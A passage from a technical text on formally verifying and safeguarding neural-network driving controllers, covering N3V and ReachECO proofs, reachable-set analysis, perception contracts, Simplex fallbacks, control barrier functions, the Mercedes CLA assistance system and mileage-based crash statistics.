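In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a cruise-control rule they have already proved safe in KeYmaera X, then check that a network never breaks it. This way, they don't have to track the car's motion over time.

In their example the car ahead keeps a constant speed. Let p be the gap, c the closing speed, B the hardest braking and T the longest time between decisions. The invariant is that p is positive and at least c²/2B, so that full braking can still prevent a collision. Suppose the controller changes the closing speed at rate e, which is negative when the car brakes. After T seconds the closing speed is c + eT and the gap is p − cT − eT²/2. The rule permits e if

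p − cT − eT²/2 > (c + eT)² / 2B

and if the gap does not reach zero during the cycle. It always permits full braking.

For example, let B be 8 m/s² and T be 0.1 seconds, and suppose the car is 26.5 metres behind and closing at 20 m/s. If it holds its speed for that time, the gap shrinks to 24.5 metres, but bringing the closing speed to zero would then take 25 metres, so the rule forbids this. Braking at 2 m/s² is just enough, so the network's output is acceptable here only if it commands braking of about 2 m/s² or more.

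The network must meet the corresponding requirement at every combination of gap and closing speed that satisfies the invariant. ModelPlex, the tool that produced a runtime monitor in the work on following distance, derives this requirement from the proved model. The proof covers every choice that the rule permits, so it also covers a network that makes only permitted choices. Checking the network once, without simulating the car, therefore establishes safety over unlimited time.

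The rule contains squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. N3V, a program by Teuber and colleagues, replaces each curve with a conservative approximation made of straight segments and passes the result to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a possible violation, N3V examines the surrounding region in which no ReLU unit switches on or off. The network is linear there, so N3V can test the original condition exactly and discard false alarms.

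### What the cruise-control check found

Teuber and colleagues trained two networks by reinforcement learning, one with 128 ReLU units and one with 256. N3V's analyses took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network produced unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to collisions in simulation.

N3V lists every region where the network is unsafe, so retraining can focus on those regions. The researchers started about 13% of the new training runs inside them, and did this twice. N3V then proved the network safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

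The proof covers a very simple situation in which the car ahead never brakes and the network receives the exact gap and closing speed. The braking limit is 100, which would be about ten times gravitational acceleration if the units are metres and seconds. The later model by Prebet and colleagues, in which the car ahead can brake, is closer to real traffic.

Even so, N3V did far more than four other tools on the same problem. Teuber and colleagues gave those tools only 0.009% of the states that N3V had covered. One took 711 seconds to prove that the system would stay safe for a tenth of a second, and the other three reached no verdict. N3V analysed all the states in 124 seconds, with no limit on how long the system runs.

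A second experiment shows why good test results can be misleading. The group trained a network to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship flew 30,000 time steps without crashing. N3V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions cause a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

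The largest network that the group verified had 270 ReLU units. The steering networks in the fog study had up to 100,000, but that study's verifier covered only a narrow set of images at each point on the road, whereas N3V covers the network's whole range of inputs.

### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining may introduce new mistakes while removing old ones. Correcting only the action just before a collision may not work, because the collision may already be unavoidable. With B at 8 m/s², a car closing at 20 m/s with a 24-metre gap will crash whatever it does. The repair therefore has to change an earlier decision.

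Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe a method that searches backwards for that decision. Their program, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible inputs into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each. It proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate forwards from the starting states until some of the states the car could reach are unsafe or certain to become so.
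2. Look for a different action at that point that keeps the car safe.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action that keeps the car safe for one step longer.
4. Combine the changes, making sure that no cell needs two different actions, and calculate forwards again.

On cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five controllers the group had trained and proved them safe for unlimited time. The proof covered about 96% of the starting states from which an approaching car could still avoid a collision. The repair took about two seconds and changed 8% of the cells on average when the program was given the states from which a collision was unavoidable. Given only the definition of a collision, it took 19 seconds and changed 13%, with full braking as the only replacement action. The repairs also raised the average reward on the original training objective from 2,434 to 3,861.

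Kresse and colleagues used N3V to find the unsafe regions of ordinary ReLU networks, then retrained the networks on those regions. This also produced certified controllers, but it took about half an hour on average and changed the action in almost half of the cases. ReachECO's small, exact patches require an unusual kind of network made of lookup tables, because an ordinary ReLU network has no cells to patch.

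In another task, a simulated car behaved safely in all 1,000 test runs but still failed verification. It passed after ReachECO changed 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller had a rare fault that testing missed or whether the failed verification was a false alarm.

### How reachable sets grow

Such false alarms come from how these programs calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from given starting states within a given time. Calculating this set exactly is usually impossible, so a program calculates a larger set that is certain to contain it. As with CROWN's limits, the car is proved safe if the larger set contains no collisions, but that set can include collisions that could never happen.

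The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a car starts within 1 metre of the lane centre, and at each step its controller halves the offset y by moving the car −y/2 metres sideways. After one step the car is within half a metre of the centre. But a program that keeps separate ranges for the offset and the movement will add an offset of 1 metre to a movement of half a metre in the same direction, and calculate that the car could be 1.5 metres away. After ten steps the calculated range is about 58 metres on either side, although the car is actually within about 1 millimetre of the centre.

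The combination is impossible because the controller moves right only when the car is on the left. A better program keeps track of this dependence, as CROWN does within a network. Splitting the starting range into small pieces also helps, but requires repeating the calculation for each piece.

### A racing car that steers by lidar

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) calculated reachable sets for a one-tenth-scale racing car whose network turned lidar distances directly into steering. The car drove along a corridor at up to about 2.4 m/s and turned right at a corner. They wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds.

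In a corridor, if a wall is d metres away and a lidar ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the measured distance is d/cos φ. This formula magnifies uncertainty when φ is large. With a wall 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by less than a millimetre for a ray that points straight at the wall, but by 27 centimetres for a ray at 75 degrees. Near the corner, a small change in position can also make a ray hit a different wall, so the program has to follow both possibilities.

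To keep the sets small, the group split the strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, or narrower if the proof failed. For one typical network, each of the 40 pieces took about 80 minutes, so the proof of a seven-second drive used more than 50 hours of processor time. Only about a tenth of that time went on the network, and the rest went on the car's motion and the lidar model.

The real lidar produces 1,081 rays, but these networks used only 21. The program verified seven of the twelve networks, stopped without verifying four, and crashed on the other. With 41 rays, it verified most of the strip for one network, though two of the 100 pieces did not finish within 24 hours. With 61 rays, it did not finish.

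### Where the real car departed from the model

Ivanov and colleagues then tested all twelve networks in a real corridor with the same dimensions as the model. Shiny surfaces sometimes reflected a lidar ray away, so the lidar showed open space where there was a wall. They ran each network ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with the corridor unmodified. The totals below come from their published results for each network.

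| Result of verification | Networks | Safe runs, most reflections covered | Safe runs, unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified in pieces of 0.5 cm | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Verified only in pieces of 0.2 cm | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not verified | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The proofs assumed that the car's lidar always measures the distance to the wall, so the crashes do not contradict them. The group traced crashes to faulty lidar readings, which still occurred in the covered corridor. When they removed five lidar rays near the corner in simulation, one of the verified networks was safe in only 24% of runs.

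When the reflections were covered, the verified networks were safe in 91% of runs and the others in 90%, which does not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving. The size of the pieces was more informative. The two networks that needed narrower pieces were probably more sensitive to small changes in their inputs, and both did very badly once readings went missing. But this evidence is weak, because the group had trained both with an older learning algorithm, and other networks trained that way also did badly.

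The group could reproduce the faults in simulation but could not train a network to cope with them. An attempt to prove these networks safe with missing rays would therefore probably have failed, and that failure would have been a correct warning that they could not handle the faults.

### Why there is no equation for a camera image

A lidar reading in a bare corridor depends only on the car's position and heading, but the brightness of a camera pixel also depends on the sun, the wear of the paint, water on the road, skid marks and everything else in view. A car one metre left of the lane centre could record countless different images, and nobody can write a condition on the pixels that describes exactly those images.

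Researchers therefore replace the camera with something they can analyse. Each replacement moves the boundary between what they prove and what they estimate from data:

| Replacement | What the mathematics establishes | What comes only from data |
|---|---|---|
| A contract limiting perception errors | The car is safe as long as every error is within the limits | How often real errors are within the limits |
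| An image generator | The car is safe for every image the generator can produce | How well those images cover the ones a camera records |
| A table of error probabilities | The chance of an accident, if the table is right | The table itself |
| A learned world model, which predicts the next image from earlier ones and the car's action | The car is safe for every sequence the model can predict | Whether the model is right about both the images and the car's motion |

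### A contract on perception errors

A perception contract states how wrong the lane detector may be before the controller can no longer keep the car safe. Take a car that updates its steering ten times a second. Let y be its true offset from the lane centre and z the offset that the lane detector reports. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the car's heading and suppose the controller moves the car sideways by 4.5% of the reported offset at each step:

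next offset = y − 0.045z

Suppose the safety condition is that the offset must never grow. At y = 0.6 metres, the next offset is no larger than 0.6 metres if z is between 0 and about 27 metres. The detector may therefore be wrong by up to 0.6 metres in either direction. In general, the permitted error equals the offset, because with a larger error the detector could place the car on the wrong side of the centre and make it steer outwards.

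A weaker condition is that the offset must stay within 1.2 metres. This permits much larger errors near the centre, because a single wrong step cannot take the car far:

| True offset | Permitted error if the offset must not grow | Permitted error if it must stay within 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 26.7 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 25.6 m |
| 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 13.9 m |
| 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |

Either column is a complete contract. If every error stays within it, the condition holds after each step, and therefore for as long as the car drives. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works.

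A real detector must be tested to see how often it meets the contract. Suppose an engineer tests one on 300 images recorded near y = 1.2 metres, and the error is within the limit on 285 of them. A standard statistical bound gives 90% confidence that the true share is at least 88.8%, which is the measured 95% minus a margin of 6.2 percentage points. At ten images a second, a detector that violates the contract on 11% of images does so about once a second. A single violation may move the car only a few centimetres outwards without causing a crash, but the proof no longer applies from that moment.

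In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues built contracts of this kind for LaneNet, a widely used lane-detection network, on a simulated electric car. Their contracts cover heading as well as offset. They divided the possible positions and headings into up to 160 cells. In each cell they measured LaneNet's typical bias, then calculated how far a reading could be from that biased value without breaking the safety condition. Allowing for the bias matters because a controller may still be safe with a detector that always reads 20 centimetres too far left, since the error is predictable. They also checked the controller's actual C code against the contract, which covers programming errors as well as mathematical ones.

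The group then tested LaneNet on at least 300 simulated images per cell, with three types of road in daylight and at dawn. In several cells, more than 90% of the readings met the contract. Hardly any did near the centre of the lane, because the car's error was not allowed to grow and the permitted error in the readings was therefore almost zero (see the table's second column). This problem disappeared when the group required the car only to stay within a fixed boundary. The remaining failures were in cells where a large offset and a large heading error together put the car in real danger.

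LaneNet met the contract more often when the test included only two-lane roads. A contract can therefore help engineers choose an operational design domain by showing on which roads the detector is accurate enough. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the share of good readings as the probability that the car is safe. Their test images were spread evenly over all positions in a cell, but a real car spends most of its time in a few of those positions.

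### Generated images in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s, using greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a second network to generate these images from the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

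Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The group divided the aircraft's possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells and used a network verifier to find the range of steering commands in each. From these ranges they calculated which cells the aircraft could enter next. If it starts anywhere across the runway's width with a heading within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. The cells in that region lead only to one another, so the aircraft never leaves it.

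The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. To estimate what it leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated how far each of their 10,000 training images was from the nearest generated one. They found that one version of the generator drew the runway only as it appears between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on that version would have left out every image with a dash. The version they used was much closer to the training images but did not match them exactly.

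Even a perfect match would not show how the aircraft behaves on a real runway, because the training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch. The group left other weather and times of day to future work.

### Larger images, and a slower controller that is easier to verify

Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, examined how much of the calculated set the aircraft could not actually reach. The method of Katz and colleagues calculates the steering range separately from the aircraft's position, which enlarges the set as in the lane example. It also rounds the result up to whole cells at every step. Cai and colleagues tracked how steering depends on position and rounded up only every second step, which reduced the final region from 661 cells to 240.

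They then applied the approach to emergency braking, using images 24 times as large. The car approaches a stopped vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s, and a network sets the braking force from the image. The grid has 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed.

With rounding at every step, the program could not prove any cell safe, not even one for a car 60 metres from the stopped vehicle and barely moving. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, but this can take it just over the edge of its cell. The program then treats it as if it could be anywhere in the next cell, including the far side. After 99 such steps, or about five seconds, the calculated set reaches the stopped vehicle.

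Rounding only every third step let the program prove 2,669 cells safe. Simulations showed that 3,463 were unsafe, and 3,868 remained undecided. Cai and colleagues then made the controller brake five times a second instead of 20. This made the car slightly worse at stopping, and the number of cells that were unsafe in simulation rose by 4.4%. But the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moved further between roundings. The program therefore proved more cells safe for the worse controller, which would mislead a regulator who compared only that number.

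The generator for the braking system has four extra numbers to represent differences in the surroundings, but Cai and colleagues let each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. The proof therefore probably covers little variety in the images at any given distance. Cai and colleagues expect that more variety, higher resolution and generators that produce video will require faster verification. The same obstacle applies to world models because they have to predict whole sequences of images.

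### Measured error probabilities

Each of these proofs gives every permitted error or image equal weight, however rare. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead calculated the probability of an accident. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's offset and heading on a taxiway from 360-by-200-pixel colour images.

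The group ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its mistakes. For heading, they sorted the answers into three classes:

| True class | Reported as 0 | Reported as 1 | Reported as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table and a similar one for offset replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a reported class at random using the probabilities in these tables, the controller responds to it, and the aircraft moves. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation, which uses only the network's outputs. Since the percentages come from a finite number of images, the group also calculated a confidence interval for the result.

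The model treats each error as independent of the last, but errors in real images often persist from one image to the next. In the table, TaxiNet reports class 2 as class 0 in 37.7% of images. Under the model, the chance of this happening five times in a row is 0.377⁵, or 0.8%. If the cause is a shadow that stays in view for five images, the chance could be close to 37.7%. Persistent errors are also the most dangerous, as the patches that misled openpilot showed.

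Păsăreanu and colleagues added a runtime check that accepts an image only if it satisfies rules they had extracted from the network. About 82% of the images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode. This offers some protection against persistent problems if the check detects them.

The group also assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by using separate tables for bright and dark conditions. TaxiNet's system had a low probability of error in bright light, and a single table would have hidden how much its safety depended on the light. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network misreads 2% of bright images and 40% of dark ones, and that half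 of all drives are in the dark. A combined table gives an error rate of 21%, and so a 0.9% chance of three errors in a row. The true average chance is 3.2%, and nearly all of that risk comes from drives in the dark.

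## A learned driver with an engineered safety system: Nvidia and the Mercedes CLA

None of the proofs so far covers a network large enough to drive a production car through a city. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz are trying to avoid needing such a proof in MB.Drive Assist Pro, a driver-assistance system for the Mercedes CLA and several other models. A learned network drives the car, and a conventionally engineered safety system runs alongside it. In principle, engineers then have to prove only that the safety system can prevent a crash whatever the network commands.

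### What the companies have disclosed

MB.Drive Assist Pro follows a navigation route from start to destination, including lane changes, junctions and traffic lights. It is a Level 2 system on a scale defined by the engineering organisation SAE, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no human needed anywhere). At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz have also used the term "Level 2++", but La Rocco points out in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that it is not in any standard. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* lists ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, and no lidar.

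In its announcement of the car, Nvidia describes an end-to-end network for "core driving" and a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. According to Nvidia's product page, the classical stack has its own perception and planning. The learned side runs Alpamayo, the driving model that *ReasonBreak* attacked.

Accounts of how the two systems interact differ. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described a "policy and safety evaluator" that hands over to the simpler system when confidence is low, as quoted in TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*. Hogan's *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro* instead describes a layer of hard-coded rules, such as stopping at stop signs, that the network must work within. A handover triggered by low confidence would not happen when the network is confident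 but wrong, whereas a fixed rule could reject a bad plan whatever the network's confidence. The car may use both designs. Nvidia does not explain in its announcement or on its product page which command takes priority when the two systems disagree, or how often the safety system intervenes.

Nvidia calls the classical stack "safety-certified" on the product page, but does not name the standard, the certifier or the certified parts. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers to development processes certified by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company. Process certification means that engineers follow an approved procedure, but does not establish how reliably the finished software detects obstacles.

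On 20 November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced that Germany's vehicle authority had approved the system under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reports that selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were to get early access in December. Hogan reported in mid-November that a beta test in California was about to begin. Mercedes-Benz plans to start sales in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027.

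American CLA buyers can already pay $1,950 for a limited version that helps with steering, lane changes and parking, according to CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany*. Mercedes-Benz has sold a system under the same name in China since late 2025, but it built that system with Momenta, a Chinese company, so the record of those cars will be of little use for judging Nvidia's design. As of early December 2026, Nvidia's design is not yet on general sale for city driving anywhere.

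### Simplex: an untrusted driver and a trusted fallback

The general principle is the Simplex architecture introduced earlier. An untrusted controller, here the network, does the normal driving. A trusted fallback controller is simple enough that engineers can prove it keeps the car safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. In every cycle, a switching condition determines which controller's command the car carries out.

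Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the fallback is to brake at 8 m/s². By the earlier formula, the car needs 39.1 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the network commands a constant speed, so the car will travel 2.5 metres before the next check. The monitor accepts the command only if the car could still stop after those 2.5 metres:

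| Distance now | Distance at the next check | Distance needed to stop | Command carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 57.5 m | 39.1 m | The network's: hold speed |
| 41 m | 38.5 m | 39.1 m | The fallback's: brake at 8 m/s² |

At 41 metres from the obstacle, the car can still stop 1.9 metres short of it by braking immediately. A monitor that tested only whether the car could stop from its present position would let it continue for another cycle. Full braking would then start at 38.5 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at 11 km/h. The system therefore has to switch to the fallback before the car reaches the last point from which it can stop in time.

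Brakes also take time to respond. With a delay of 0.3 seconds the car travels another 7.5 metres, so the monitor must switch at about 49 metres. If its designers forget the delay and it switches at 41 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 34 km/h.

With the delay included, the guarantee does not depend on the network. The monitor accepts only commands that leave enough room for full braking, so by the earlier braking proof, the car would stay clear of the obstacle even if the network produced random numbers.

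Engineers also need a rule for handing control back to the network. In the 41-metre example without a brake delay, 0.8 seconds of hard braking slows the car enough for the monitor to accept one more cycle at constant speed. If the network still has not reacted to the obstacle, the brakes would release for a tenth of a second and then engage again. This is safe but unpleasant, and confusing for the driver behind, so designers usually require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it.

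### Changing the command as little as possible

A control barrier function limits the network's command instead of replacing it. Let h be the spare distance, which is the distance d to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v² / 2b

where v is the car's speed and b is its full braking. The car is safe as long as h is not negative. If the commanded acceleration is a (negative for braking), h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). The method requires that h never shrink faster than in proportion to its own size:

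−v(1 + a/b) ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its size can approach zero but never pass it, so the car always keeps enough room to stop. Rearranging gives a limit on the command:

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

If the network's acceleration is below this limit, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter lowers it to the limit and no further. With γ at 1 per second, b at 8 m/s² and the car at 25 m/s, the limits are:

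| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30.9 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20.9 m | −1.3 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10.9 m | −4.5 m/s² |
| 41 m | 1.9 m | −7.4 m/s² |

At 60 metres, the filter does not change the network's command if the network is braking at 2 m/s². If the network holds its speed instead, the filter adds braking of 1.3 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. A filter active since 70 metres will have slowed the car well before 41 metres, so the near-emergency braking in the last row should rarely be necessary. When the command also includes steering, the filter solves a small optimisation problem each cycle to find the permitted command closest to the network's.

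γ determines how early the filter acts. With γ at 2, the car may still hold its speed at 60 metres, and the filter requires braking only from about 52 metres. A small γ makes interventions gentler but more frequent. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes this as a common trade-off in barrier methods, which often give the normal controller less freedom in return for provable safety.

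### When both systems miss the same obstacle

Both methods need the distance to the obstacle. If perception reports 60 metres when the true distance is 41, the Simplex monitor accepts the command it should have replaced.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore separates safety systems that use machine learning from those that do not. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a permitted block of airspace needs only its own position, which a conventional navigation system can supply. A car's safety system must locate other road users, which usually takes learned perception, and engineers have no proof for learned perception comparable to the one for the braking rule.

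The problem is worst when the safety system relies on the main system's perception of the road. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise two proposed safety layers for this, including the Safety Force Field, an earlier Nvidia design. Nvidia says the classical stack has its own perception, which should help if one network misses something visible in the sensor data. But Mercedes-Benz lists a single set of sensors, and ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres, so at speed both systems probably depend on the same cameras and radars. The radars help in glare and fog, but less if heavy spray or a dirty bumper impairs them too.

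Multiplying the two systems' failure rates, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did for sensing, underestimates how often both fail if they struggle in the same conditions. If each system misses one obstacle in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million encounters. But suppose all the misses happen in difficult conditions, which account for one encounter in 1,000, and each system independently misses one obstacle in ten there. Each still misses one in 10,000 overall, but both miss the same obstacle once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times as often. Adding the second system then reduces missed obstacles by a factor of ten, rather than the 10,000 expected if all misses were independent.

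Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that two systems fail independently, because a test would have to be large enough to observe their extremely rare joint failures. They also expect unusual situations to keep appearing no matter how many the developers have covered. They think a second system is still useful, but how much it helps is hard to establish.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a layered design modelled on nuclear power stations, where an operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system is the last resort. In a car, a learned driver and a separate learned safety system would handle most hazards, with a conventional emergency brake behind them. The learned safety system would make the cruder emergency brake less likely to operate. It could also use a simpler picture of the road, placing a protective box around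 each object without identifying it. Such a system would not have depended on whether it classified Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle. However, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even this simpler perception would be hard to verify.

The last layer also has gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against side-on collisions at junctions.

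### When the fallback is dangerous

The braking example assumes that stopping is safe, but it is unsafe to stop on a railway crossing, or to brake hard on ice or just in front of a heavy truck. In one of Guan and Li's simulations, based on a recorded drive, a car approaches a red light as another vehicle pulls in from the side. The original planner brakes, then brakes harder, and the two vehicles collide. When a safety override speeds the car up slightly and moves it to the left, the car gets past. The other vehicle followed its recorded path and could not react, so the collision might not have happened on a real road. But a fallback that can only brake could not have produced the safer manoeuvre.

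A fallback can also be wrong for a situation its designers never considered. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally a sensible response to a collision, and dragged the pedestrian several yards.

The driver is the final fallback in the CLA. WardsAuto notes that the car lacks the full "fail-operational" design of Level 3 and 4 systems, which is meant to keep the car under control after a component fails. Mercedes-Benz requires a hand on the wheel in cities, although Hogan often drove for about five minutes without a reminder. A driver can take over from a system that hesitates at a junction, but can help much less in the braking example. At 41 metres and 25 m/s, the collision is 1.6 seconds away, which is less than the 2.5 seconds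 often assumed for a driver to react.

Even a reliable fallback prevents only the hazards that its switching condition covers. On La Rocco's test drive in Berlin, the car turned right so assertively that a cyclist had to swerve around it. A rule that intervenes only when a collision is otherwise unavoidable might have permitted this turn, because the cyclist had room to swerve. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, which a collision check would not have prevented.

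### The cost of intervening too often

*AUTOAGENTO* provides some of the clearest measurements of what runtime checks do to a learned planner. It tested them in CARLA on the standard and altered routes of Fail2Drive, adding one component at a time to a planner called SparseDriveV2:

| Added to the planner | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.445 | 63.4% |
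| Rules that check each path | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| Rules and improved perception | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| Rules, improved perception and a recovery planner | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Rules and a recovery planner, with true object positions | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The rules alone prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because slowing down or stopping was often its best option. Better perception improved both measures by finding obstacles that the planner had missed and removing false ones that had caused needless interventions. With the recovery planner, which can steer around an obstacle or reverse, the car completed more routes than it did with braking, but it also had more collisions. The recovery planner relies on a general-purpose AI model that takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, so it suits a blocked road better than an emergency.

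Simpler monitors did worse on a subset of the same routes. SparseDriveV2 completed 63.8% of these routes by itself. It completed 55.6% with a monitor that braked whenever the car broke the safe-distance rule, and 46.3% with one that slowed the car whenever the planner was uncertain. The uncertainty monitor resembles the handover that Huang described, except that Nvidia's car has a second driving system to take over. The lower completion rates do not show that the monitors made the car less safe. *AUTOAGENTO* does not report their collisions separately, and the overall driving score, which includes a penalty for collisions, rose slightly with both monitors.

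On a real road, needless braking also risks rear-end collisions. Guan and Li tried to design an override that intervenes only where it would help. They trained one network to estimate whether the original planner would stay safe from the current state, and another to estimate whether a correction could bring the car back to a state the planner could handle. The override starts when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and a recovery looks possible, and stops when the first estimate rises above 0.9. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. Guan and Li prove that the method leaves the planner's safe behaviour unchanged if both estimates are exact. Trained networks give only approximate estimates, so the proof does not cover the system they tested.

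They tested the override in simulation on 1,708 scenarios based on recorded city driving. The original planner had collided or left the road in 244 of them, and the override made 117 of these (48.0%) safe. It kept 1,451 of the other 1,464 (99.1%) safe. Retraining the whole planner on the same dangerous scenarios made 45.5% of them safe, but kept only 59.5% of the safe scenarios safe. This is good evidence for correcting a planner selectively instead of retraining all of it.

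The override also made 13 safe scenarios unsafe, so the number of unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140, a net reduction of 43%. Without the override, one scenario in seven was unsafe in this test. If fewer than about 1.8% had been unsafe, an override that fixed and caused problems at the same rates would have made more scenarios unsafe than it fixed. Dangerous situations are probably rarer than that in everyday driving, but the override would probably also make fewer mistakes there, because the test deliberately included many unusual and hazardous scenarios.

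## What miles on the road can show: the Waymo and Tesla records

Proofs and runtime monitors depend on some knowledge of how a driving system works, but anyone can estimate a fleet's crash rate from the miles it has driven and the number of crashes it has had. This is true whether the software consists of a few equations or a network with billions of weights. The drawback is that serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a fleet must drive many miles before its rate of serious crashes can be estimated reliably.

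### What a clean record excludes

Let r be the chance of a crash in any one mile, and assume that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is then

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The chance that a fleet with a crash rate of r per mile drives n miles without a crash falls to 5% when rn is about 3. By the rule of three, a crash-free record over n miles therefore excludes, at 95% confidence, any crash rate above about 3/n per mile.

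Tesla's AI chief claimed on 22 July 2026 that the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). By the rule of three, 380,000 clean miles rule out only rates above one incident per 127,000 miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the Austin streets it serves have one injury crash per 308,000 miles. Those drivers would have a 29% chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash, and a 94% chance of doing so without a serious one. Tesla's claim is therefore compatible with a fleet that has more than twice as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers.

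Compton's report also doesn't define "notable". *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July in Tesla's reports to NHTSA. At that rate, about eight had happened by the day of the claim, so Tesla must have considered them too minor to mention. The rule of three tells us little about safety if a company decides which crashes count after they have happened.

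### Why deaths need hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to rule out a rate that high. The current rate is probably a little higher. An article quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* puts US road deaths at more than 39,000 a year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles in that time. At the resulting rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need roughly 250 million miles.

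The required mileage is much larger for a fleet that has some fatal crashes and is only moderately safer than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is 124 at the human rate and 99 at the fleet's rate. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 through chance, so the gap of 25 is just large enough to detect reliably. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

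Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Fleets are now much larger. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March, and its total through June was 271 million, so it drove about 51 million miles in three months. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would take about 55 years.

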